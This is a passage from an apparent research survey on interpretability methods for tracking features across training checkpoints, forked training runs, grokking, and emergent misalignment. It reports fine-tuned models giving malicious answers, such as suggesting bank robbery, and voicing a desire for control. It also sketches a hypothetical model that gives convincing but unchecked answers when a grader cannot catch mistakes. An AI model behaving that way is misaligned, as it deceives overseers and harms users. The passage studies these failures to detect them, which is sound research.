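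Alignment claims are also harder to test because nobody can yet write down the mechanisms they describe as exactly as the algorithm for modular addition. For sycophancy, for example, researchers have a persona vector, a direction in activation space that tracks the trait, but no equation for the computation behind it. Nanda and colleagues used excluded loss to calculate how much of their model's behaviour would remain without the mechanism. Researchers can't yet do this for sycophancy, though they can follow its persona vector through training.

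## Tracking learned features from one checkpoint to the next

Probes and progress measures both require researchers to say beforehand what they are looking for. A model may also learn something that nobody thought to name. To find it, researchers can break a checkpoint's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

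activations ≈ constant + f₁ × d₁ + f₂ × d₂ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is how strongly the feature fires on the current token. Most features don't fire on any given token. Researchers name a feature afterwards by reading the passages where it fires most strongly.

### The matching problem

If researchers train a separate autoencoder on each of two checkpoints, feature 512 in one has no connection with feature 512 in the other, because each autoencoder orders its features arbitrarily. Matching features by direction isn't reliable either, because directions rotate during training. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* reports that in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, most features' directions after about step 1,000 were nearly at right angles to their directions before it. Researchers who compared only directions would conclude that the model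 had forgotten almost everything and started again.

One way to avoid matching features between checkpoints is to train a dictionary on the final checkpoint and apply it to the others. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, did this for 25 checkpoints of a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, using exam questions from many academic subjects. Fewer than 3% of the concepts they tracked were active in the first 1,000 steps, and over 99% were active at the end. But the share fell by 31.8 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 55.9 points over the next 10,000. The team suggests that the model may have reorganised its features, or that training may have become less effective for a while. The method can't show which explanation is right because, like a fixed probe, it can't distinguish a missing concept from one that lies in a different direction. The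 dictionary also has no entry for a feature that the model learned and then lost before the final checkpoint.

Researchers can instead match features by the tokens on which they fire. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained independent autoencoders on seven checkpoints of two Pythia models. They ran the same 20,000 tokens through each checkpoint and paired features whose firing correlated at 0.5 or higher. About 50 features in each model stayed matched through most of training. At step 1,000 these features already fired on much the same tokens as they did at the end, but their directions were almost unrelated to their final ones. The way the team selected the features partly explains the stable firing but not the change of direction, so the change is better evidence that a model can keep a feature while changing the direction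 that represents it. *Sparse Features Through Time* also reports successful matches between separate autoencoders, in a smaller Pythia model. That project's long-term aim was to estimate how likely deceptive alignment is.

### One dictionary for every checkpoint

A crosscoder makes matching unnecessary by learning a single dictionary for several checkpoints at once. For each token x, it combines the activations aₜ(x) from every checkpoint t into one firing strength per feature:

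fᵢ(x) = g(Σₜ eᵢₜ · aₜ(x) + bᵢ)

The encoder weights eᵢₜ are different for each checkpoint, bᵢ is a constant, and g sets low values to zero. Each checkpoint also has its own decoder, which rebuilds that checkpoint's activations from the shared firing strengths:

rebuilt aₜ(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) × dᵢₜ + cₜ

The direction dᵢₜ can change from one checkpoint to the next, but the firing strength fᵢ(x) is shared across all checkpoints. A feature is therefore identified by the inputs it responds to, however far its direction rotates.

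Training adjusts all of these weights to minimise

loss = Σₜ |aₜ(x) − rebuilt aₜ(x)|² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ Ω(fᵢ(x) × |dᵢₜ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, which keeps the number of active features low. In the simplest version, Ω leaves its input unchanged. The penalty includes |dᵢₜ|, the length of the decoder direction, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the firing strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

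Researchers read the decoder norm, |dᵢₜ|, as the strength of feature i at checkpoint t. If a checkpoint lacks the feature, any norm above zero makes both parts of the loss worse, so training pushes the norm towards zero. *Evolution of Concepts* checked this reading by training probes at each checkpoint to predict when a feature fired. The probes made smaller errors where the decoder norm was larger, with an average correlation of −0.87.

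Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, instead train autoencoders in sequence. Their method, SAE-Track, starts each autoencoder from the weights of the previous checkpoint's autoencoder. The model changes little between nearby checkpoints, so feature 512 in one autoencoder is usually recognisable as feature 512 in the next, and later autoencoders need less than a twentieth of the usual training steps. Developers could run SAE-Track during a training run, whereas a crosscoder needs all its checkpoints in advance and more compute for each one. For three checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, training a crosscoder takes roughly 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

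SAE-Track identifies a feature by its place in the autoencoder's dictionary. Some entries changed meaning during training, and it is hard to tell whether the model's feature changed or the autoencoder reused the entry. Xu and colleagues also measured feature formation more directly. They took the 25 tokens on which a feature fired most strongly at the end of training and, at each earlier checkpoint, measured how much more alike the model's activations were on those tokens than on random ones. Features for single words were present almost from the start, while those for broader concepts formed gradually. This measure doesn't depend on an entry keeping its meaning, but it leaves out features that disappeared during training because it starts from the final ones.

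### Statistics first, then features

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* applied crosscoders to the middle layers of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The team used 32 of the 154 public checkpoints, including 20 from before step 10,000. The larger of the main dictionaries had 98,304 features.

Some features existed in the random starting network and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, some abruptly and some slowly. The typical new feature then lasted for more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. Only 21 checkpoints come at step 1,000 or later, so it lasted for nearly all the rest of training.

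The loss falls fastest before most of these features exist. To find out what the model learns in that period, the team compared its predictions with how often each token occurs and how often each token follows another. The predictions soon matched both statistics, and the loss approached the lowest value a model could reach with those statistics alone. The team therefore divides training into a statistical learning phase and a feature learning phase. Hoogland and colleagues' small transformer also began by learning which token tends to follow which.

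The same division appeared in two Pythia models with other seeds and in a GPT-2 model, and it didn't depend on using all 32 checkpoints. It describes the middle layers better than the earliest ones, where most features are present from the start. Complex features tended to peak later, but only weakly. The correlation was 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation, so a claim that a particular concept must form late because it is complex would need its own evidence.

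A feature can also appear at a different point in training from the mechanism behind it. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, induction features appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000, or from about 21 billion tokens onwards. In Olsson and colleagues' models, induction heads formed between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The models differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that some of these features are later refinements of a mechanism that already worked.

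### From features to performance

To connect features with behaviour, the team used sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", in which the model must choose a verb that agrees with a distant noun. They paired each sentence with a version in which the noun had the other number, then estimated every feature's contribution:

contribution = (firing on the original − firing on the altered version) × slope

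The slope is how much the model's preference for the correct verb changes as the feature fires more strongly. Features for plural nouns appeared first. Features that mark phrases such as "near the desk", or the ends of such phrases, appeared later, and three of these were each the largest contributor at different times. The model therefore changed how it solved the task during training.

These scores are approximations, so the team tested them by removing features. Removing a few tens of the highest-scoring features disrupted performance, and keeping only those largely restored it. Random features had far less effect. On a harder task, which asks who receives an object in a sentence with two names, removing the top features hurt performance but keeping only them wasn't enough to restore it, so the crosscoder had found only part of that mechanism.

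Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied similar grammatical tasks in three 1-billion-parameter models, Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM. They chose four checkpoints of each, mostly where accuracy or activations changed sharply, and trained crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time. They then estimated how much the removal of each feature would reduce the model's preference for the correct word at each checkpoint, and calculated

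share at checkpoint t = |effect at t| ÷ total of |effect| over the checkpoints compared

They call this the relative indirect effect. The table gives some of the results for Pythia.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 53% | 33% | 15% |
| The noun "woman" | 55% | 10% | 34% |
| Plural nouns for people | 2% | 68% | 30% |
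| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0% | 18% | 82% |
| Prepositions | 0% | 1% | 99% |

Pythia's accuracy rose from near chance to over 90% by 4 billion tokens and then levelled off, but the features that mattered kept changing. BLOOM, a multilingual model, at first had separate features for the same grammatical role in different languages. It later replaced many of them with shared ones, although Hindi and Arabic shared fewer. Much of this sharing developed between 55 and 341 billion tokens, when accuracy was almost constant.

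The shares don't reflect the direction of an effect, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does harm at another looks shared. The comparison also has no checkpoint between 4 and 286 billion tokens, so the table can't show when the later features took over.

### Features that only look new

A crosscoder can follow a feature as it rotates, but a constant decoder norm doesn't guarantee that the feature still affects the output in the same way. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) describes how a network can lose a skill while its activations still contain the relevant feature, because the feature moves and later layers go on reading the old direction. When Stecher and colleagues restored the step-1,000 directions of the roughly 50 stable features in the final checkpoint of their smaller model, its loss rose by 0.96 nats, about as much as when they removed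 those features completely. To avoid missing such changes, researchers can measure a feature's effect on the output, as well as its strength, at every checkpoint.

The sparsity penalty causes a different problem, because it can make a weak feature seem absent. Suppose that a feature, when it fires, contributes an amount s to the activations at one checkpoint. With the simplest penalty, the crosscoder will choose the contribution p that minimises

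(s − p)² + λp

A feature with true strength s gets a strength of p = s − λ/2, or zero if s is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.3, a feature whose true strength grows from 0.1 at one checkpoint to 1 at the next gets strengths of 0 and 0.85. It looks new at the second checkpoint, although the model already had a weak version of it at the first.

The penalty also doesn't discourage duplicate features. A feature with firing strength 1 and decoder norm 1 at each of two checkpoints has a penalty of 2λ. Replacing it with two features that fire on the same tokens at the same strength, one with norms 1 and 0 at the two checkpoints and the other with norms 0 and 1, gives the same total penalty and rebuilds the activations equally well. *Evolution of Concepts* expects crosscoders to avoid duplicates because they waste space in the dictionary, but a large dictionary has more room for them.

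The team found such a case. Three features in the largest dictionary responded to long passages of repeated text, but each existed during a different stretch of training. The number of features for this concept grew with the size of the dictionary, even though each checkpoint after step 2,000 had almost exactly one. The team thinks such splitting is rare and mostly limited to features that fire often. They suspect the concept's firing pattern changed slightly over time, in which case the split exaggerates a real change.

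Before calling a feature new, researchers can repeat the analysis with a smaller dictionary and look for an older feature that has a similar direction and fades as the new one appears. They can also train a probe to predict when the new feature fires, using activations from a checkpoint where the feature's decoder norm is zero. If the probe does much better than a control, that checkpoint already contained the information.

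### Dictionaries that disagree

The features an autoencoder learns depend on its random seed as well as on the model. Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that two autoencoders trained on the same activations of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Delisle and Tan (2026), who cite this result in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found rates of 44–68% in their own tests. So if autoencoders trained independently on two successive checkpoints share only half their features, the model may still have hardly changed.

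Researchers can measure the background rate of apparent feature births and deaths by training two dictionaries on the same checkpoint and counting the features that appear in only one. They can also restrict their claims to features that recur in several dictionaries. Good reconstruction can't replace this check, because different sets of features can reconstruct the same activations equally well. Bayazit and colleagues' crosscoders reconstructed the activations well with each of three seeds, but this doesn't show that they learned the same features each time.

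Delisle and Tan found that, surprisingly, the features that matter most to a model recur less reliably than others in several models, including three sizes of Pythia. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another dictionary, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. They attribute this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few activation dimensions at certain tokens, often regardless of what the text says. These values can cause a single direction to account for 70–99.9% of the variation in a middle layer.

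A single feature could represent the direction of the massive activations, but so could several features that each point partly along it, if their other components cancel out. Each seed produces a different set of these features. Removing one upsets the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, which makes the feature look important. Massive activations also make reconstruction look better than it is. If one direction holds 97% of the variation and the dictionary rebuilds it almost perfectly, the fractional error on everything else is about 33 times the reported figure. An autoencoder for one Qwen model explained 99.96% of the total variation but missed a third of the variation outside the dominant direction.

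These experiments used autoencoders trained on one model at a time, so they don't show how badly crosscoders are affected. The agreement results in *Evolution of Concepts* are probably less affected, because subtracting the activations on the altered sentence cancels any feature that fires equally on both versions. Stecher and colleagues' removal experiments didn't include this comparison. In the smaller model, nearly all the damage came from removing 19 stable features that the team couldn't label with confidence, while removing the other 32 had almost no effect. Massive activations could explain part of this.

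Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction from the activations before training the autoencoder, then add it back to the output. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Penalizing firing strength also worked, raising the share for GPT-2 from 6.4% to 94.9%. But this kind of penalty can hide weak features in a crosscoder, so removing the direction looks safer for work on checkpoints. Neither method addresses the ordinary disagreement between seeds.

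### When the story didn't predict the feature

In a hypothetical example, the training story is that fine-tuning rewards accurate answers and will therefore produce a model that reports what it believes. A probe could test whether the model represents the truth. A crosscoder might also find a feature that fires on questions the grader probably can't check and that grows stronger during fine-tuning. If removing it changes the model's answers, anyone defending the story has to explain what the feature does. The model may use it to express more uncertainty on hard questions, which would be harmless, or to give whatever answer sounds convincing when nobody can catch a mistake.

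These explanations predict different results. If the feature expresses uncertainty, strengthening it should make the model more cautious. If it tracks what the grader can catch, it should be weaker after training with a grader that can check every answer. As with POLCA's clusters, researchers would need a new run to test these predictions. A similar open-ended search found persona features in misaligned models.

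A large dictionary contains tens of thousands of features, so researchers also have to decide which ones to investigate. Stecher and colleagues tried to use firing patterns at step 1,000 to predict which features would belong to the stable group at the end. Only four of their 37 top choices were correct, though that was about nine times the rate expected by chance. Ranking features by their effect on a specific behaviour is more useful for testing an alignment claim, as long as massive activations don't distort the ranking.

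Finding no unexpected feature is much weaker evidence. Each crosscoder in these studies covered one layer and left part of that layer's activations unexplained. A feature that is weak or fires only in rare situations may be missing from the dictionary.

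## Changing the run to test what caused what

These methods can show when something changed in a model, but if two things changed at the same checkpoint, one didn't necessarily cause the other. For example, induction heads and the jump in in-context learning might both result from the ability to combine layers. More frequent checkpoints wouldn't settle this, because two effects of one cause can also appear one after the other.

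The most direct way to test a training rationale is to change the training. Removing a component after it forms tests whether the model needs it at that point. When Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from small models that had only attention layers, almost all the in-context learning disappeared. The result was the same from the start of the transition onwards, which makes it unlikely that the capability began elsewhere and moved to the heads later. But these tests can't show whether another mechanism would have taken their place if the heads had never formed.

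### Forked runs

In a forked run, researchers train two or more copies of one checkpoint and vary a single factor between them. They would:

1. Choose a checkpoint from before the event they want to explain.
2. Copy it, along with the running averages that the training algorithm uses to calculate its next update. The parameters alone are often not enough to resume a run exactly.
3. Change one factor in some of the copies, such as the data or the objective, and leave the others as controls.
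4. Train all the copies for the same number of steps.
5. Compare them using measurements chosen in advance.

Each version needs several copies trained with the data in different orders, because copies can end up different even without any deliberate change. If the controls differ from one another by five points on a test, a five-point gap between one changed copy and one control is little evidence that the change had an effect.

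Changing only one thing is also hard. Researchers who remove some examples must either train on fewer or add replacements. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Borkar and colleagues in which deleting some people's personal information from the training data could make a model memorise more of what remained. A fork shows the effect of the whole change, including side effects like this one.

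### Comparing the copies

Researchers can compare the finished copies with any of the earlier methods, or check whether training took them to the same region of low loss. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, did the second with image classifiers. They copied a network at step k, trained both copies to the end on the same images in different random orders, and then blended the two sets of parameters, W₁ and W₂, in 30 different proportions:

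barrier = highest error of αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂ − average error of W₁ and W₂

Here α runs from 0 to 1. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected. Frankle and colleagues counted any barrier below two percentage points as zero.

For all but the smallest network, copies made before any training ended up separated by a high barrier, and some of the blends did no better than guessing. The barrier disappeared when the copies were made slightly later, 3% of the way through training for one small network and 16–20% for two larger ones. Later copies also have less time to drift apart, so the team repeated the test on two of the networks with a full-length run for every copy and got the same results.

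After that point, the order of the data no longer determines which region the network reaches. This is relevant to the dispute over whether a model's path through training matters, but it only covers the effect of data order. Different data could still send the copies to different regions, and language models may not settle as early as these classifiers.

A missing barrier also doesn't show that two networks use the same mechanism. Suppose one copy of a game-playing agent seeks the coin and another seeks the right-hand edge. If the coin is at the edge in every test level, both agents and every blend of them could perform without error. Researchers testing an alignment claim should therefore measure the barrier on inputs where the competing explanations predict different behaviour. It is somewhat safer to infer from a barrier that the mechanisms differ. Barez and colleagues describe a conjecture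 by Lubana and colleagues (2023) that networks separated by a barrier must differ in mechanism, unless they have the same internal units in a different order.

### Making induction heads easier to form

Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture from the start of training instead of forking a run partway through. An attention head decides where to look by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each earlier one. To continue "A B … A" with "B", an induction head needs the key at "B" to carry information about the "A" before it. Normally an earlier layer supplies this, but the team's "smeared key" supplies it directly:

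new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1.

If induction heads are the main cause of the jump in in-context learning, one-layer models should now show the jump, and deeper models might show it sooner. If the heads are one of several major causes, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. One-layer models did show the jump, and deeper models showed it earlier.

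The smeared-key experiment also counts against the idea that learning to combine layers was the real cause, since a one-layer model has no layers to combine. But smeared keys help any mechanism that uses the previous token, so the experiment isn't specific to induction heads. Olsson and colleagues rate the experiment as medium-strength evidence for small models and weak evidence for large ones, where other mechanisms may also contribute.

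A more detailed theory could predict how far a change will move the transition. Muşat and colleagues proved that training moves their simplified transformer through only 19 dimensions of its parameter space, and found that three of these account for the induction head. Their result on context length comes from studying those three.

### Suppressing grammatical attention

Saphra's point that causal claims need interventions applies to the attention heads that specialise in grammatical relations. She and her coauthors carried one out. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained BERT, a language model that fills in blanked-out words, with an extra term in its loss:

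loss = prediction loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words)

A positive λ discourages this attention and a negative λ encourages it. The table shows averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. In the grammar test, the model chooses which of two sentences is acceptable, so guessing would score 50%.

| Grammatical attention | Prediction loss | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
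| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

The scores support a weaker claim than Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the specialised heads are necessary for complex grammatical ability. The suppressed model still made about 70% of the normal gain over guessing, and the seven-point difference is only about twice its standard error. The team accepts that the model eventually finds other ways to do some of what these heads do. The penalty also discourages strong attention between related words, whatever the model uses it for. A control that penalised attention between random pairs of words would show how much of the damage comes specifically from losing grammatical attention.

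The runs with temporary suppression show that its effect depends on when it ends. Around step 6,000, well before the grammatical heads normally form, the suppressed model's loss dropped as it learned some alternative strategy. When the team lifted the penalty before this drop, the heads formed sooner and more strongly than usual, although the benefit to the model's performance faded in longer runs. Lifting it during the drop produced the worst models on every measure. When the team lifted it later, grammatical attention never rose suddenly. If the team had forked the run at only one of these points, they could have concluded that suppression helps, does lasting damage, or prevents the structure from forming, depending on the point they chose.

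### Damaging the data early or late

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, tested whether a network can recover from bad early data. They trained image classifiers on blurred pictures for varying lengths of time, then switched to clear ones for another 160 epochs (passes through the training set). Every network therefore saw as many clear pictures as a network trained only on clear pictures. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40–60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and its final error was up to three times the normal rate.

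They then moved a 40-epoch period of blur to different points in training. The blur did the most damage when it began around epoch 30, while the network was learning fast, and little or none when it began much later. A fixed learning rate gave similar results over a longer timescale, so the usual fall in learning rate during training probably doesn't explain why late blur did less damage. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, a 2022 follow-up on networks with two inputs, also found that longer early blur did more lasting harm, especially in deeper networks.

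Starting with pure noise did less harm than starting with blurred pictures, perhaps because a network learns from blur to ignore fine detail but learns nothing about pictures from noise. Networks that started with upside-down pictures or scrambled labels recovered quickly once the data were corrected.

The networks trained on scrambled labels learned wrong answers and still recovered, which is evidence against the idea that a bad goal learned early will survive later correction. The lasting harm came from the failure to develop basic visual features. It isn't clear whether a goal is more like a label or more like a visual feature, so claims about goals need to be tested separately.

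### Predicting ungrokking and semi-grokking

Research on grokking provides the best example of how to test a claim about training. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) started with an explanation of why networks memorise their training data long before they learn the general rule. They used it to predict the results of experiments that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported, and then ran those experiments.

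Their explanation relies on weight decay:

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (parameter norm)²

One circuit is more efficient than another if it gives equally confident answers with a smaller parameter norm, which measures the overall size of the parameters. The general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, so the network memorises first, then shifts to the general circuit. In a simulation that replaced the circuits with two ready-made lookup tables, grokking did not occur if the general table was less efficient or if the network learned both tables at the same speed.

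A memorising circuit has to store something for every example, while a general one already handles new examples. In a hypothetical case, memorising takes a norm of 5 plus 1 for every 100 examples, and the general rule takes a norm of 20 for any number of examples. The general rule then becomes more efficient than memorising above 1,500 examples. Varma and colleagues call this crossover the critical dataset size.

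They first checked the assumption behind it. As the dataset grew, networks trained on random labels, which they can only memorise, needed larger parameters, while networks that relied almost entirely on the general circuit did not.

The next, more surprising prediction was that a network that has learned the general rule should go back to memorising if it continues training on fewer examples than the critical size. They called this ungrokking. The rule still answers every remaining example correctly, so if networks keep a rule once they have learned it, nothing should change. Their theory also implied that final accuracy would fall abruptly as the subset shrank past the critical size, and that the strength of weight decay would not affect final accuracy. If weight decay just wore away the general circuit, stronger weight decay should have done more damage.

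To test this, they copied networks that had learned modular addition perfectly and trained the copies on subsets of the data, varying the subset size and the amount of weight decay. Accuracy on the pairs outside the subset fell from nearly perfect to near zero over a narrow range of subset sizes, and the curves for different amounts of weight decay almost overlapped. Ungrokking also occurred on other tasks. The only change to the data was to remove some of it, so this differs from the forgetting that often happens when networks train on new material.

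The last prediction was semi-grokking, in which a network trained on a dataset near the critical size ends up with a mixture of both circuits and mediocre accuracy on new cases. The team trained ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes, and at least 6 of the 200 runs clearly did this. This is weaker support, because the theory also allowed for no semi-grokking at all, with every network settling on one circuit or the other.

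Varma and colleagues admit that their account is incomplete, because grokking can also happen without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent has a bias similar to weight decay's, but testing this would require new predictions. They also expect large models to have many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies, which might make the changes less sharp.

Developers could test an alignment rationale in the same way. Suppose they argue that a model acquired the intended goal because a simpler proxy fails on certain training examples. If simplicity still favours the proxy, continuing to train without those examples might bring the proxy back, and developers with a precise rationale could predict how many of the examples are needed to prevent this. The test could reveal a mistake in their reasoning even if the original run produced a well-behaved model.

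### What repeated seeds add

A fork starts from a single run, and that run may be unusual. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) lets researchers see how much runs vary, with ten seeds for each of five Pythia model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs are separate from the start, and each seed changes both the initial parameters and how the data are arranged into batches, so researchers can't tell from the collection which of the two causes a difference.

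Among models of the same size, accuracy rose at similar times in most runs, and probes for linguistic information followed similar curves. But models with similar scores often gave different answers. On multiple-choice tests, agreement between models trained with different seeds settled about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. With four equally common answers, two models would choose the same one about 62% of the time.

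Two of the 50 runs, both among the ten largest models, clearly departed from the pattern, with sudden jumps in loss and poor final accuracy. A hidden Markov model fitted to measurements of the parameters showed the two runs diverging long before their scores fell, but van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably.

If 4% of runs depart from a pattern, ten runs will all follow it about two-thirds of the time. Ten matching runs therefore rule out only departure rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence. This comparison would also miss a run that had normal loss and accuracy but an unusual mechanism.

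Researchers still need interventions even if they train more seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues point out that early transitions may be too consistent across seeds to show whether they are connected to the formation of particular circuits. If two events happen at the same step in every run, researchers can separate them only by changing the training.

### Larger models and the cost of forking

Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on much larger models, *Deep Ignorance* (2026), in which O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of the pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models didn't acquire the targeted knowledge, and it was difficult to bring out through fine-tuning. This is strong evidence that the filtered text was the source of the knowledge. But the data was filtered from the start of training, so the experiment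 can't show when the text mattered. To test that, researchers could fork a partly trained model and continue training some copies with the text and others without it.

The amount of computing needed depends on where the fork starts and how far the copies have to run. Suppose researchers fork a Pythia model at step 10,000 and train five copies of each of two versions. Running all ten to the end takes as much computing as 9.3 full training runs. If the claim is about something that should happen by step 20,000, they can stop there and use only 0.7 of a full run's computing. If the claim is that a property persists, they have to keep training the copies for as long as the property is supposed to last.

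Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because their budget didn't cover as many seeds and checkpoints of a larger model. They mention a 2024 project by Madaan and colleagues that trained ten seeds of a 7-billion-parameter model, but its checkpoints aren't public. Researchers can try a fork on small models first, although the mechanism may form differently in a large one. Forks from the end of pretraining usually take far less compute, because fine-tuning is much shorter than pretraining. They can show what the fine-tuning data changed, but not how the model acquired the concepts it had before fine-tuning.

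## Emergent misalignment: following a proposed mechanism through fine-tuning

Because fine-tuning takes little compute, researchers have been able to study one alignment failure across hundreds of runs. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and other narrow datasets produce it too. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When they asked for quick ways to make money, the model's suggestions included robbing a bank.

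These results contradict a natural training rationale, which is that fine-tuning on a narrow task changes only how the model does that task. They raise the question of what else the training changed.

### The claimed mechanism and its rivals

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, including malicious and reckless ones. Such characters are more likely to give bad answers, so strengthening one of them lowers the loss on bad data. This also strengthens the character's other habits, so the model becomes misaligned on other subjects.

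*Where is the Mind?* (2026) gives a reason why fine-tuning on insecure code might make a model malicious more broadly. Fine-tuning can have much the same effect as adding a fixed vector b to the activations on every input. If v is the direction of a malicious persona and b = α × v, fine-tuning amounts to steering the model towards that persona with strength α. Increasing α may be easier than learning to write insecure code while behaving normally everywhere else.

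At least two other explanations compete with the proposed mechanism. The model might learn many separate bad habits, each of which spreads to questions that resemble the training examples. Or fine-tuning might wear away the model's safety training and expose behaviour that was there before. The three explanations imply different results for a run with frequent checkpoints.

| What to check | Stronger persona | Separate habits | Lost safety training |
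|---|---|---|---|
| Features at early checkpoints | Features for malicious characters strengthen before broad misbehaviour appears, or along with it. | Different features strengthen for different habits. | Features for refusing requests and for the assistant role weaken. |
| Behaviour at middle checkpoints | Unrelated kinds of misbehaviour increase together. | Misbehaviour starts near the training topic and reaches other topics later. | The model drifts back towards its behaviour before safety training. |
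| Persona direction removed | Broad misalignment shrinks a lot. | Only some habits shrink. | Little changes. |

One of Wang and colleagues' experiments counts against the simplest version of the third account. They repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Loss of safety training can't explain the misalignment in that model, although it could still contribute to misalignment in models that did have safety training.

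*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona account doesn't predict how coherent the persona will be, or whether the persona will explain all of the model's behaviour. This is a weakness because almost any mixture of bad answers could then count as a persona.

### Persona features in finished models

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They picked the 1,000 features that had strengthened most on 44 test questions, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best. The most effective one, which they call the toxic persona feature, responds mostly to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed misalignment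 in the fine-tuned models. How much the feature had strengthened also separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones in the domains they tested.

Because steering worked on the original GPT-4o, the model must already have been able to turn this direction into malicious answers. This supports the claim that fine-tuning draws on something already present in the model. The perfect separation is weaker evidence, because the team chose the feature by looking at misaligned models from the same experiments.

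*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made 17–35% of their answers misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after fine-tuning on good advice. About a fifth of the persona-related features selected for the study could induce misalignment. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, far more than fine-tuning did. Random features from the same pool of strengthened features almost never induced misalignment, so pushing the activations hard is not enough to cause it.

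However, how much a feature strengthened during fine-tuning did not predict its effect when steered. In two of the models, the features that induced misalignment most strongly failed to suppress it across all three domains. A feature that can cause misalignment is therefore not always one that fine-tuning relied on. Vetter and colleagues also found that refusal and assistant-identity features were weaker after bad fine-tuning, and that strengthening such features reduced misalignment. The lost-training account predicts this, so both processes may contribute.

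It is also unclear how many personas are involved. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, which other features could produce. Several personas could explain these differences, but the more personas the account includes, the harder it is to distinguish from an account based on separate habits. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning may also damage the model's ability to keep its personas distinct.

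### Where the persona comes from

If the persona comes from pretraining, changing the pretraining data should change how far misalignment spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tests this in a small artificial setting where every task has an aligned and a misaligned version. Researchers pretrained models on different amounts of misaligned data, aligned them, and then fine-tuned them on one misaligned task. For the hardest task, more exposure to misaligned data in pretraining increased the spread to other domains, relative to the change on the trained task, from about 0.20 to 0.37. This is direct evidence that pretraining data affects the spread, but the lowest exposure tested was 32.5%, so the effect of having no misaligned data in pretraining remains untested here.

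Vetter and colleagues started from the features that induce misalignment and searched a million web documents for text that strongly activated them. They found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did.

The simple version of the persona account predicts the wrong result here, because it implies that training on text about villains should strengthen a villainous persona. A defender could reply that stories teach the model to write about villains, whereas bad answers teach it that the assistant is a villain. Vetter and colleagues can't tell whether the question-and-answer structure or the machine-written phrasing made the difference. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues,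 2026) provides some evidence that it was the structure. They fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had posted to a question-and-answer site, and training on the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment.

But fine-tuning on the answers with the most upvotes also caused some misalignment. This is hard to explain with the persona account, since good answers shouldn't strengthen a bad character. It fits better with the idea that any fine-tuning undoes some safety training.

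### Whether the feature changes before the behaviour

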